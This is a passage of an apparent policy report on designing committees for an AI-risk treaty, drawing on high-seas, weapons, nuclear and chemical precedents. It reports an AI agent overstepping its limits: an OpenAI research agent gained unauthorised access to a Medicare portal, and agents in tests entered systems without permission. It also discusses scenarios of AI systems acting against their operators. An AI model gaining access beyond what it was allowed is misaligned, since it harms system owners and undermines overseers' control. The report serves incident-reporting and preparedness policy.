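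The high-seas committees can make recommendations, invite experts and keep lists of people to consult, but these powers do not let them impose anything on a party. Under the draft, they are also to make reasonable efforts to consult any state or Indigenous people whom a recommendation would significantly affect.

Terms of reference are harder to write for emergencies. The agreement allows the conference to adopt emergency measures between its ordinary meetings, and the draft rules let its president call a virtual meeting for that purpose. Many delegates wanted parties to receive the relevant information at least 30 days beforehand. That may be tolerable for a damaged reef, but it would be far too long if an AI system were disrupting hospitals. An AI-risk convention could authorise a committee in advance to alert all parties within hours, and leave more intrusive measures to governments.

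### The autonomous-weapons mandate

The verb in a list of tasks can matter as much as the subject. Governments found this in November 2026, when they were writing a mandate for a temporary group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework convention from 1980, and exists to produce a text by a certain date. Its mandate has to settle many of the same items as a standing committee's.

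The group had met in various forms since 2017. By September 2026 its members had agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026)). The convention's review conference in November was to decide the group's next mandate.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed an open-ended group that would negotiate for 25 days in 2027, over three sessions, and submit a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the question, circulated a slower plan for 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee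 chair proposes*). His plan had five more negotiating days in total but gave opponents an extra year.

On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for negotiations, and only five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. But the weapons convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so opposition from three of those five was enough to change the result in Geneva. About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

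The review conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. "Negotiate" would have implied that states were bargaining over rules they expected to adopt, while "develop" also covers discussions that end in voluntary guidelines.

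The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners were less pleased. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), and had accused some states of abusing consensus to block progress. Both reactions are reasonable. The new mandate requires the group to work on an instrument rather than just keep talking, but no state has to accept what the group produces, and the same states can object again in 2028.

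Standing committees are less exposed to this problem, since nobody expects them to produce a treaty. Still, a resilience committee required only to "consider" national emergency plans could do so for ten years without saying whether any plan was adequate. A mandate to "assess each plan every two years and publish the result" would be much harder to evade, and therefore harder to get a conference to adopt.

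### Members: every party or a few

An open-ended committee excludes no government. The conference is also likely to accept its recommendations, because the same governments have already argued over them. But such a committee is large and expensive. In practice a few large delegations do most of the talking, while small countries struggle to send anyone. Some high-seas delegates suggested opening the scientific body to every party and dividing it into working groups, which would make drafting easier but would force small delegations to choose which groups to attend.

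A committee with limited membership can draft more quickly, but states then compete for its seats. The high-seas draft gives each committee at least two members from each of the UN's five regional groups (Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and Others). It adds one member each from the small island states, the least developed countries and the landlocked developing countries, for a minimum of 13. The numbers are not yet agreed and remain in brackets, partly because many delegates wanted the scientific body to be as large as possible. One regional group preferred 20 to 30 members, with room for another 12 later.

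The most contested seats are on the finance committee, where the draft adds a member from each of the five largest contributors to the budget. One regional delegation objected to any seat for large contributors. Such seats could make governments more willing to pay, because they could watch how the committee raises and spends money, but they could also let states buy influence in a treaty where each party otherwise has one vote.

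The objectors are partly right. With five extra seats the committee would have 18 members, and seven of them could block a two-thirds vote. The five contributors and the two ordinary Western members add up to seven. But they would all have to vote together, and China, a party to the agreement, would probably be one of the five contributors.

Delegates also disagreed about who should choose the members who hold Indigenous traditional knowledge. Some states wanted Indigenous peoples to nominate these members themselves, through the seven regions that the UN recognises for this purpose, rather than depend on governments to do it. A knowledge preservation committee could face a similar dispute if an archive included traditional medicine or farming methods, because the people who hold that knowledge may not want a ministry to speak for them.

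### Delegates or experts

Government delegates can say what their governments will accept, and a recommendation they have agreed on carries some political weight. But they follow instructions, so they may have to oppose a finding that would embarrass their government, even when they privately think it is right.

Independent experts are freer to report bad news, and they usually know the subject better. The high-seas agreement uses them for its scientific body, whose members serve "in their expert capacity". But the parties nominate them and the conference elects them, which limits their independence. A scientist who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy the government that nominated her. Some countries therefore wanted members of the compliance committee to stay out of any discussion about the party that nominated them.

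Governments can also disown advice from experts more easily than advice from delegates. If 15 scientists recommend that states limit the sale of some AI product, a minister can reply that no government agreed to it. This risk seems worth taking for committees that mainly give technical advice, such as which file formats an archive should use. The choice is less clear for a resilience committee, because the people who would act on its advice run power grids, hospitals and emergency services, and many of them work for governments. One workable arrangement is a committee of experts who serve in a personal capacity, a minimum number of whom must have managed an emergency.

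Detailed rules on qualifications are slow to write. Suggested fields of expertise for the high-seas scientific body included oceanography, data science, economics and law. Some delegates preferred to leave the list out because arguing over it could delay agreement and it would be open-ended anyway. The commission attached a list to its draft, which does little harm if governments treat the list as guidance.

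The suggested terms of office ranged from two years to six. The draft sets a four-year term and limits members to two terms. Short terms bring in new expertise, which matters a lot in AI, but members who leave after two years have barely learned how the treaty works. Some delegates suggested staggered elections, in which only part of the committee changes at a time. With four-year terms, electing half the members every two years would be a sensible compromise.

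The commission did not agree on whether the first conference could elect the members. If the conference doesn't elect them, the scientific body might not exist until the second conference, as allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* points out. The draft rules provide for yearly conferences at first, so the delay would be about a year. Some states proposed choosing candidates before January so that the committees could start immediately afterwards. An AI-risk convention could avoid the problem by having governments nominate candidates as soon as enough states had ratified it.

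### The chair and the decision rule

Under the high-seas draft, each committee elects a chair and vice-chair from its members for two years, with some regard to rotation between regions. A treaty could instead have the conference appoint the chair. This gives the chair more authority outside the committee, but a political quarrel at the conference can then leave the committee without a chair.

The chair's powers matter more than how the chair is chosen. The draft lets the chair decide when efforts to reach consensus have failed and a vote can be held. Every member has a veto if the chair never makes that decision, and members have no reason to compromise if the chair makes it after an hour. The 24-hour pause under the Chemical Weapons Convention would remove some of this discretion. Delegates also disagreed over whether the chair should vote and whether the chair or the conference should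 set meeting dates.

Some delegations wanted the committees to work only by consensus. The version that delegates discussed in March 2026 allowed a simple majority as a last resort, but other delegations thought that scientific advice needed broader support and proposed a two-thirds or four-fifths majority. The final draft sets the threshold at two-thirds.

Consensus is easier to justify in the conference, which can commit states, than in a committee that only advises. If one member can block a committee's recommendation, the conference may never learn that the other 14 agreed. But a recommendation that passes by eight votes to seven is easy to ignore. Committees can avoid this by sending the conference a report with both opinions, which was one of the high-seas suggestions. For technical questions this is often the most useful result, because delegates can see what the disagreement is about.

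The same thresholds have different effects in the full conference. *African States Must Help Write the Rules* counts 104 parties, 22 of them African. The agreement requires a three-quarters majority for rules on sharing benefits from genetic resources. If every party votes, such a proposal needs 78 votes to pass, and the African parties would need five allies to reach the 27 votes that block it. They would need 13 allies to block a proposal that requires a two-thirds majority. The 12 December deadline for joining in time for the first conference therefore matters to the 32 African states that are not yet parties.

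### Observers, confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Committees often depend on researchers, companies and campaign groups that have no vote. Admitting them as observers brings in information and makes it harder for governments to misreport what happened. But members speak less frankly with an audience, and well-funded observers can dominate a small meeting.

The high-seas draft opens committee meetings to accredited observers unless two-thirds decide to close them. Campaigners wanted any closure to be temporary and exceptional. Delegates also disagreed about who could be an observer. Many would have let a single party's objection keep an organisation out, while others replied that this would break the agreement's promise that rules on participation would not be "unduly restrictive". Singapore suggested a compromise, under which the conference could settle a disputed application as a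 question of procedure. A simple majority decides such questions, so one hostile government could not exclude a critic.

Openness by default needs an exception for AI. A committee on emergencies might receive a report on how an AI system broke into a power company, and publishing the details too early could help somebody repeat the attack. Closing every meeting would go too far, because most reports contain some lessons that are safe to share. The committee could split each report into a public summary and a restricted annex. It could also set a date on which it must reconsider the restriction, since officials would otherwise have little reason to release the annex.

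The high-seas delegates faced a milder form of this problem over commercial data. Some wanted committees to be able to withhold reports, and two regional groups wanted the duty of confidentiality to bind observers as well as members. Civil society groups asked for a clearer definition of "proprietary and confidential", since companies could otherwise apply the label to any information they did not want to disclose.

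Conflicts of interest would be worse in an AI committee than in most others. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or depend on them for research money. Excluding all of them would make the committee independent but less well informed. A more practical rule would require members to publish their financial interests each year and leave the room for any item affecting a company in which they have a stake. Developers' employees could still answer questions as invited experts without a vote.

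Someone also has to enforce such a rule. Civil society groups wanted the high-seas committees to judge their own members, because the committees know the facts. One delegate doubted that the conference, as a political body, could run what would amount to court proceedings. It is also awkward for colleagues to judge each other, so an ethics officer in the secretariat might investigate, and the committee could then decide without the member concerned.

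### Money, reports and an end date

A committee can draw on the treaty's regular budget, to which all parties contribute, or on voluntary gifts. Voluntary gifts are easier to agree on, but they are less reliable and donors tend to fund the subjects they like. The high-seas parties plan to use a voluntary fund to help representatives of developing countries attend the conference and its committees (UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026)). Without this help, seats reserved for poor countries may stay empty. CLAM, a Latin American group of states, stressed in a position paper (2025) that funding must be secured so that experts from developing countries can take part in the scientific body. It also suggested that the body could meet just before or after the conference, which would save some members a second flight.

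Virtual meetings are cheaper still, and the draft allows them. Some delegations preferred to meet in person. Their concerns included poor connections in many developing countries, time zones and the security of the link. Security matters more when participants are discussing a flaw in an AI system.

Reporting clauses should contain a date and an obligation to respond. Under the high-seas agreement, the scientific body only has to provide reports to the conference, but the conference must consider the capacity-building committee's recommendations and act on them "as appropriate". That wording makes it easy for the conference to do nothing, but the clause still puts the recommendations on the agenda. Without such a duty, a report can easily end up as one of many documents that delegates merely "take note of". Delegations also asked for deadlines well before each conference, since governments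 need time to read a report before responding.

Finally, the document can include an end date. The high-seas committees have none, because the agreement itself created them, although the draft provides for reviewing their terms of reference. The weapons group has two years. An end date focuses attention and makes it easier for doubtful states to agree, but it also gives opponents a chance to weaken the mandate or refuse to renew it. Where the conference works by consensus, a single party can do either. For a permanent task such as maintaining an archive, a review date is therefore safer than an expiry date.

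### A worked example with 15 seats

Suppose the parties to an AI-risk convention want a committee of 15 to advise them on AI emergencies. They give two seats to each of the five regional groups, two more to the least developed countries, and three to states that host large AI developers. This division is an illustration and does not come from any published draft.

The terms of reference need to define the host seats. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention's 41-member executive council, where 16 seats go as a rule to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, as measured by published data. For AI, the parties could rank states by how much computing power companies in each country devote to training models. Governments would have to report the figures, because companies treat some of them as trade secrets. The terms of reference should also bar any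 state from holding two seats. Otherwise the United States could take a host seat and a Western one, and China a host seat and an Asian one.

If all 15 members vote, the three decision rules work as follows.

| Rule | Votes to adopt | Votes to block | Who could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | 1 | Any member |
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 | For example, the African, Asia-Pacific, Latin American and least developed members together |
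| Two-thirds | 10 | 6 | For example, the African, Asia-Pacific and least developed members, or the three hosts with any three others |

Under consensus, the division of seats hardly affects who can block a recommendation, because every member has a veto, including the hosts. Under a simple majority, the eight members from Africa, Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the least developed countries could adopt a recommendation that all three hosts oppose, for instance that developers pay for emergency equipment in poorer countries. A two-thirds rule would require those eight to win over two more members, who could both come from Eastern Europe.

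Negotiators who treat the last seat as a minor concession could change the result under both voting rules. The hosts and the two Western members have five votes, one short of the number needed to block a recommendation under the two-thirds rule. If the parties moved one seat from the least developed countries to the hosts, the hosts and Western members would have six votes and could block any recommendation. The eight would also fall to seven and lose their simple majority.

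These groups won't always vote together. The United States and China could easily disagree about an incident involving a Chinese model, and Africa's members may want different things. The groups are most likely to vote together when a proposal would cost the hosts money or make their companies reveal how their models work.

Absences matter too, because most treaties count only members who are present and voting. If seven members stayed away or abstained, eight would remain, and the three hosts alone could block a two-thirds decision. A quorum of 12 voting members would prevent that, because blocking a decision would take at least five votes. But four absent members could then stop the committee from voting at all.

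The best of the three rules depends on what the committee does. For advice on emergencies, the two-thirds rule seems best. It stops one government from suppressing a warning, and it requires enough support that the conference would find the warning hard to dismiss.

Two five-day meetings a year would cost roughly $390,000 on the assumptions below. The unit costs are illustrative round figures, which a real secretariat would replace with local prices. The committee pays for travel by the eight members from Africa, Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the least developed countries, and the other members' governments pay for theirs.

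| Item | Assumption | Cost per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 8 members, each with a $3,000 fare and six nights at $400 | $43,200 |
| Interpretation | 14 interpreters for six languages, five days at $1,000 | $70,000 |
| Translation | 60 pages into five languages at $200 a page | $60,000 |
| Room and equipment | Fixed sum | $20,000 |
| Total | | $193,200 |

The two meetings cost $386,400. A full-time official to prepare them and follow up might add $200,000, for a yearly total of $586,400. Split equally among 100 parties, that would be less than $6,000 each, though most treaties charge richer countries more.

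Working in several languages accounts for two-thirds of the cost of a meeting. Working only in English would save $260,000 a year, but it would exclude many good candidates from the seats that the parties had carefully distributed. Doubling the committee to 30 members, 16 of them funded, would add only about $86,000 a year. But if the committee were open to every party and 70 delegates needed funding, the two meetings would cost more than $1 million.

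## A resilience committee

A committee of 15 that meets for two weeks a year cannot run an emergency response, because hospitals could start losing their records before its members had arranged a call. A resilience committee can do useful work before and after an emergency, but other people have to be on duty during it.

### The emergencies to prepare for

The most familiar emergency is a cyberattack on essential services such as electricity, water, hospitals or payments, where criminals or a hostile government use AI to find weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, Australia's Department of Home Affairs has warned agencies that frontier AI is cutting the time an attack takes from days to hours. The department also told them that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected,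 and should fix the basics they have neglected. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) asks organisations to rehearse their response plans and keep recent, tested backups that an intruder cannot change or delete.

A second kind of emergency is an attack that nobody intended. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by searching websites and running software. They sometimes enter computers they have no permission to use. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a test in which OpenAI's models had accessed Hugging Face, an online library used by AI researchers. If an agent enters a computer in another country, the victim may not be able to tell an accident from espionage, so a quick explanation from the developer's government could prevent a diplomatic crisis.

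The third is a wider loss of control, in which AI systems keep acting against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop them. It is the hardest to prepare for, since responders might have to work without the networks, cloud services and AI tools they normally use. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues used scenarios of loss of control, cyber threats and biological weapons to look for gaps in how US government agencies would detect and respond to each. In 2025, a RAND Europe team led by Elika Somani studied loss of control alone and found that governments and developers had no common standard for recognising such an incident. A treaty committee could help to write that standard.

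### Committee work and duty work

Emergency work has four stages: preparation, notification of people who may be affected, assistance from outside, and recovery, which includes restoring services and repairing the cause. Each stage includes some work that suits a committee and some that needs staff on call day and night.

| Stage | Committee | Staff on call |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Define types of incident, review national plans, design exercises | Keep contact details current and test them |
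| Notification | Decide what a warning must contain | Receive, check and forward warnings at any hour |
| Assistance | Agree terms on cost, liability and secrecy in advance | Match requests with offers of help |
| Recovery | Study what went wrong and recommend changes | Pass on repairs and track unmet needs |

Keeping staff on call around the clock would cost more than the committee itself. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works perhaps 1,760 of them after holidays and training, so filling one post at all hours takes five people. Keeping two people on duty would take ten. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a full-time official, ten staff would cost $2 million a year, more than three times the yearly cost of the 15-member committee. An organisation that already has a duty office could do the work for less.

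### The nuclear accident conventions

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to other countries for almost three days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation first. Within months, governments negotiated two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. Both now have more than 120 parties.

The duty to notify applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and add details such as the likely cause, the weather and its own protective measures as they become available. The convention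 sets no deadline in hours. The duty does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

Under the assistance convention, a state that needs help can ask any other party or the IAEA, specifying what it needs, even if the accident began elsewhere. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help, but is free to refuse. The requesting state keeps overall control of the work on its territory. The convention also covers costs, legal immunity and compensation, so that states don't have to negotiate these during an emergency.

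Under both conventions, each party names a contact point that is always available, and the IAEA has run a round-the-clock emergency centre since 2005. The IAEA also keeps a register of teams and equipment that governments are willing to lend. Neither convention relies on a committee during an accident. The closest thing to a resilience committee is a meeting every two years, where officials from the national contact points compare experience and plan exercises.

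Georgia received help under the assistance convention in the winter of 2001–02, after three men gathering firewood found two abandoned, highly radioactive heat sources and slept beside them for warmth. Georgia asked the IAEA for assistance in January. Foreign experts helped plan the recovery of the sources, and hospitals in France and Russia treated the two most badly injured men.

Notification has a weaker record. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The IAEA asked its members about the source, and none reported an accident. A large group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that processes nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so even a government that admitted such an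 accident could argue that it had no duty to notify. Any duty triggered by harm allows this argument, and it would be available more often for AI, because an intrusion may do no visible damage.

### Assistance against chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has firmer deadlines. Under Article X, a party can request help if someone has used chemical weapons against it, or riot-control agents as a weapon of war, or if it faces a threat from activities the treaty bans. A government can therefore get protective equipment before an attack.

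The request goes to the Director-General of the OPCW, who immediately passes it on to all parties and to the states that have volunteered to send emergency help within 12 hours. The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and finish it within another 72, although extensions are possible. The executive council then has 24 hours to meet and 24 more to decide, by simple majority, whether the OPCW's own staff should provide further help. Without extensions, that decision can come as late as six days after the request. If there are already victims and help is urgent, the Director-General can act before the council decides, using resources that the parties have set aside for this purpose.

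Every party must choose how to contribute to these resources. It can pay into a voluntary fund, sign an agreement with the OPCW to supply help on request, or declare what kind of help it might provide. A poor country can therefore offer a few trained medics, and a rich one a decontamination unit. But a declaration of what a government might send does not set any equipment aside, so nobody can be sure it will be available when needed.

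Ukraine asked for protection under Article X in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion. The OPCW trained Ukrainian responders and helped provide equipment. Banned chemicals still reached the battlefield, and in November 2024 the OPCW confirmed a riot-control agent in samples from the front line. The assistance served its purpose of making people there safer, but enforcing the ban was up to the parties.

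An AI-risk convention could adopt most of this procedure with shorter deadlines. Six days is too long to wait during a power cut, so the duty office would need the Director-General's authority to act first in the clearest cases.

### The Adaptation Committee

The climate convention's Adaptation Committee helps countries prepare for the effects of climate change. Its 16 members serve in a personal capacity and report to the conference every year. The committee has no emergency trigger. It can offer technical support, guidance and recommendations, but it cannot require governments to build or pay for defences such as sea walls.

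UNFCCC's *Report of the Adaptation Committee* (2025) describes the practical side of this work. The committee worked with a network that supports national planning to produce a toolkit for judging whether adaptation plans are working, then held a training session on it. It also launched an online portal on the state of adaptation and was updating a guide to sources of support for national plans. These might be useful to a government with only two officials working on adaptation. The same approach would suit AI emergencies, where many countries need a model plan for running a hospital without its computers.

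However, the committee moves slowly. At its May 2025 meeting it agreed to advance its work on risk assessment in September, when it agreed on the next steps. It planned to publish its first synthesis of governments' adaptation efforts by the end of 2026, sixteen years after the parties created the committee. It has also had trouble filling seats. In September 2025 a Russian member whose term had ended before the first meeting of 2020 was still in office because nobody had nominated a successor. The same was true of a Ukrainian and a German member.

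UNFCCC's *Twenty-ninth meeting of the Adaptation Committee (AC29)* (2026) first listed the next meeting for April 2026. The meeting took place in mid-September, according to UNFCCC's *Report back on accomplished and finalized work* (2026), so the members went almost a year without meeting formally. This may have done little harm because sea levels rise slowly, but for AI, a year is long enough for a list of likely attacks to become obsolete. The resilience committee would need a way to revise its guidance between meetings, such as a small group of members who could approve urgent changes by video.

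### The Medicare portal case

A real incident helps show how a notification duty would work. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament.

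OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address used for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message 35 and a half hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, the government's own specialists, heard on 19 September.

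Of those 92 days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it told the government, and the last nine before the news reached the prime minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

The delay a rule would have allowed depends on both its deadline and when its clock starts. The table applies several possible rules to the case. OpenAI reportedly set itself the periods of six and 12 business days for disclosing incidents publicly, and 15 days is the usual limit in California's law on frontier AI. The date of confirmation in the last row is invented.

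| Clock starts | Deadline | Latest notice | Days after access | Compared with 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, 19 June | 72 hours | 22 June | 3 | 80 days earlier |
| First record, 12 August | 24 hours | 13 August | 55 | 28 days earlier |
| First record | 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | 26 days earlier |
| First record | 6 business days | 20 August | 62 | 21 days earlier |
| First record | 15 days | 27 August | 69 | 14 days earlier |
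| First record | 12 business days | 28 August | 70 | 13 days earlier |
| First record | 30 days | 11 September | 84 | 1 day later |
| Confirmation, say 9 September | 72 hours | 12 September | 85 | 2 days later |

If the reporting deadline ran from the access itself, OpenAI would have broken the rule before it knew there was anything to report. Running it from confirmation would let the company decide how long to investigate, so even a 72-hour limit could permit the whole delay. The best starting point is the first internal record that gives good reason to suspect an incident. The deadline also has to be short, since OpenAI's notice would have met a 30-day limit counted from that record.

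No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days. To shorten them, governments would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, or at least to check the records within a few days. Australia was responsible for the last nine days. A contact point with staff on duty might have saved the first day and a half of those nine and alerted the signals agency at once.

Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. A severity threshold that required states to report only serious damage would have excluded this incident, the first publicly known intrusion of its kind in Australia. States should report any unauthorised access to another state's government systems or essential services, whatever the damage, and use a shorter form for minor cases.

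Australia is now writing its own reporting duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It plans to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that the duty would also cover AI systems that don't behave as intended, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting. Both companies acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report.

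The deadline was still unclear in November. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. In the same article, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says a weakness is now attacked about 10 hours after it is detected, compared with two and a half years before AI. If he is even roughly right, 72 hours is too long for any weakness that other attackers could find.

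A national law reaches a foreign company only if the company does business in the country or its home government cooperates. Australia has some influence over OpenAI, but a small state might have none. Under a treaty, the developer's home government would require the report and pass it on.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, the two governments best placed to pass on such reports, have begun to set up a channel between themselves. Their leaders discussed an emergency line for AI in California in 2023, but at follow-up talks in Switzerland the next year the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest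 in the emergency line revived in May 2026, after the release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, alarmed both governments.

In late September the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for incidents, separate from their broader dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which agree on the channel and differ mainly over whether to call the technology "super intelligence" or AI. The White House gave no starting date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the types of incident and the information to be shared were also undecided.

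The US and China were still setting up the channel in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Bessent saying the two countries were in the process of establishing it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it the same way on the 12th. A week later, in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The US had tightened rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before that meeting. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech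 disputes linger*).

Specialists disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would qualify under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but two rivals may not want to tell each other about every misbehaving agent, so Chan's forecast is probably more realistic.

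Triolo also says that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its companies report, then an agreed threshold and technical staff. A treaty system would need the same things. If Washington and Beijing build them for each other, sending warnings to other affected countries as well would take little extra work. Until they do, a country such as Australia has to rely on the company or its own diplomats for warnings.

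### An illustrative mandate

The following illustrative mandate assumes that the convention itself requires parties to notify each other and funds a duty office, because the committee could not create the requirement or the office by its own decision.

> The Resilience Committee shall help Parties prepare for and recover from emergencies caused by artificial intelligence. It shall not direct the response to an emergency. It shall:
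>
> (a) recommend common categories of incident, and review them every six months;
>
> (b) publish every year the results of the unannounced tests that the duty office shall carry out on each Party's contact point every three months;
>
> (c) design a joint exercise every two years, part of which participants shall complete without their usual internet and cloud services;
>
> (d) prepare standard terms for mutual assistance, and review the duty office's register of the experts and equipment that Parties offer; and
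>
> (e) assess every two years whether each Party has tested fallback plans for electricity, water, hospitals and emergency communications, and publish the result without details that would help an attacker.

Three categories would probably be enough to begin with. The lowest would cover cases where an AI system gained unauthorised access to another party's government or essential services but caused no known damage, and the affected party would have to be told within 72 hours. The second would shorten the limit to six hours if the access was continuing, a service had failed or others could exploit the weakness. The third would require an immediate warning if the operator could not stop the system, even if the warning contained little more than a name and a telephone number.

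A single deadline should cover the whole chain, from the company's first record to notification of the affected government. Giving the company 72 hours to tell its own government, and that government another 72 to tell the affected one, would double the time allowed. Under the lowest category, Australia would have heard about the Medicare intrusion by 15 August, or on 12 August if other attackers could exploit the weakness.

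The Australian minister Andrew Charlton said a report should be timely, complete and sent to the right address, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The contact points provide the right address. Timeliness and completeness conflict because a full account takes days of investigation. A short first warning followed by updates, as in the nuclear system, satisfies both.

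Under mutual assistance, engineers from one country might help another rebuild a hospital's records system. Many governments would hesitate to let foreign engineers into such a network, and some would refuse specialists from particular countries. The standard terms should therefore let the receiving state choose its helpers, limit what they can see and supervise their work. Remote help is quicker but may be impossible if the network is down, so the register should include people who can travel.

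Fallback plans may be the most valuable part of the mandate. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better prepared for an attack, an accident or an ordinary software fault. The parties could agree on a standard, such as 72 hours of essential service without outside networks, and test it by switching the networks off in a few places. This would cost money that poorer states may not have, and training their staff would fall to a capacity-building committee. The standard would also do little against a loss of control over AI that lasted for months.

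### Secrecy, misuse and complacency

States can hide incidents, which is the most obvious weakness of any notification duty. The Soviet Union did so in 1986, and even a democracy with little to lose may want to control the news. After the Medicare breach, a senior official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. The emails became public in November only because a senator had asked for them.

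Neighbouring countries can detect a radiation leak even if the government responsible tries to hide it. An AI intrusion may leave traces only in the records of the developer and the victim, which makes it easier to conceal, but if the two are in different countries, each country can expose what the other hides. A treaty could let either government file a report, protect employees who disclose an incident and, as Australia plans, spare companies some penalties if they report on time. These measures would work best for commercial accidents, where the home government has little reason to lie. States would almost certainly exclude their own military and intelligence operations, as they excluded nuclear weapons from the 1986 duty to report nuclear accidents, and a committee could do little about that.

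Shared information can also help attackers. Restricted annexes would keep the details of each weakness out of the committee's public reports, but an enemy who obtained a collection of national fallback plans would still learn which power stations matter most. Each country should therefore keep its full plan and give the committee only summaries and test results. A first warning to all parties need only identify the affected product and what to disconnect, while the technical details go to the people who can repair it.

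Keeping flaws secret also does harm when many countries use the same software. In October 2026 Australia took several government websites offline for urgent repairs after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Any other government that used the language may have had the same flaws. If Burke's figure of 10 hours is roughly right, attackers would often find such flaws before a slow and secretive system warned anybody.

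The last worry is that governments with good emergency plans will take greater risks. Climate negotiators long had a similar fear about adaptation, which some campaigners saw as an excuse for not cutting emissions. The nuclear and chemical treaties suggest that preparing for disasters need not weaken efforts to prevent them. States concluded the nuclear accident conventions in 1986 and adopted a convention on reactor safety in 1994, while the parties to the chemical weapons treaty kept up protection against attack during the 26 years it took to destroy the declared stockpiles. Preparedness may still have slowed prevention in both cases, as nobody knows how fast governments would have moved without it.

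Notification probably strengthens prevention, because it gives governments evidence they would otherwise lack. Australia already had plans for national AI standards in July, but after the Medicare case it also promised a regulator and considered making it a crime for a developer to fail to prevent harm by its models. Fallback plans don't create this pressure to act, so governments are more likely to use them as an excuse for inaction. The convention could reduce that temptation by sending every serious incident report to the body responsible for safety rules and requiring it to say publicly whether the rules should change.

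## A knowledge preservation committee

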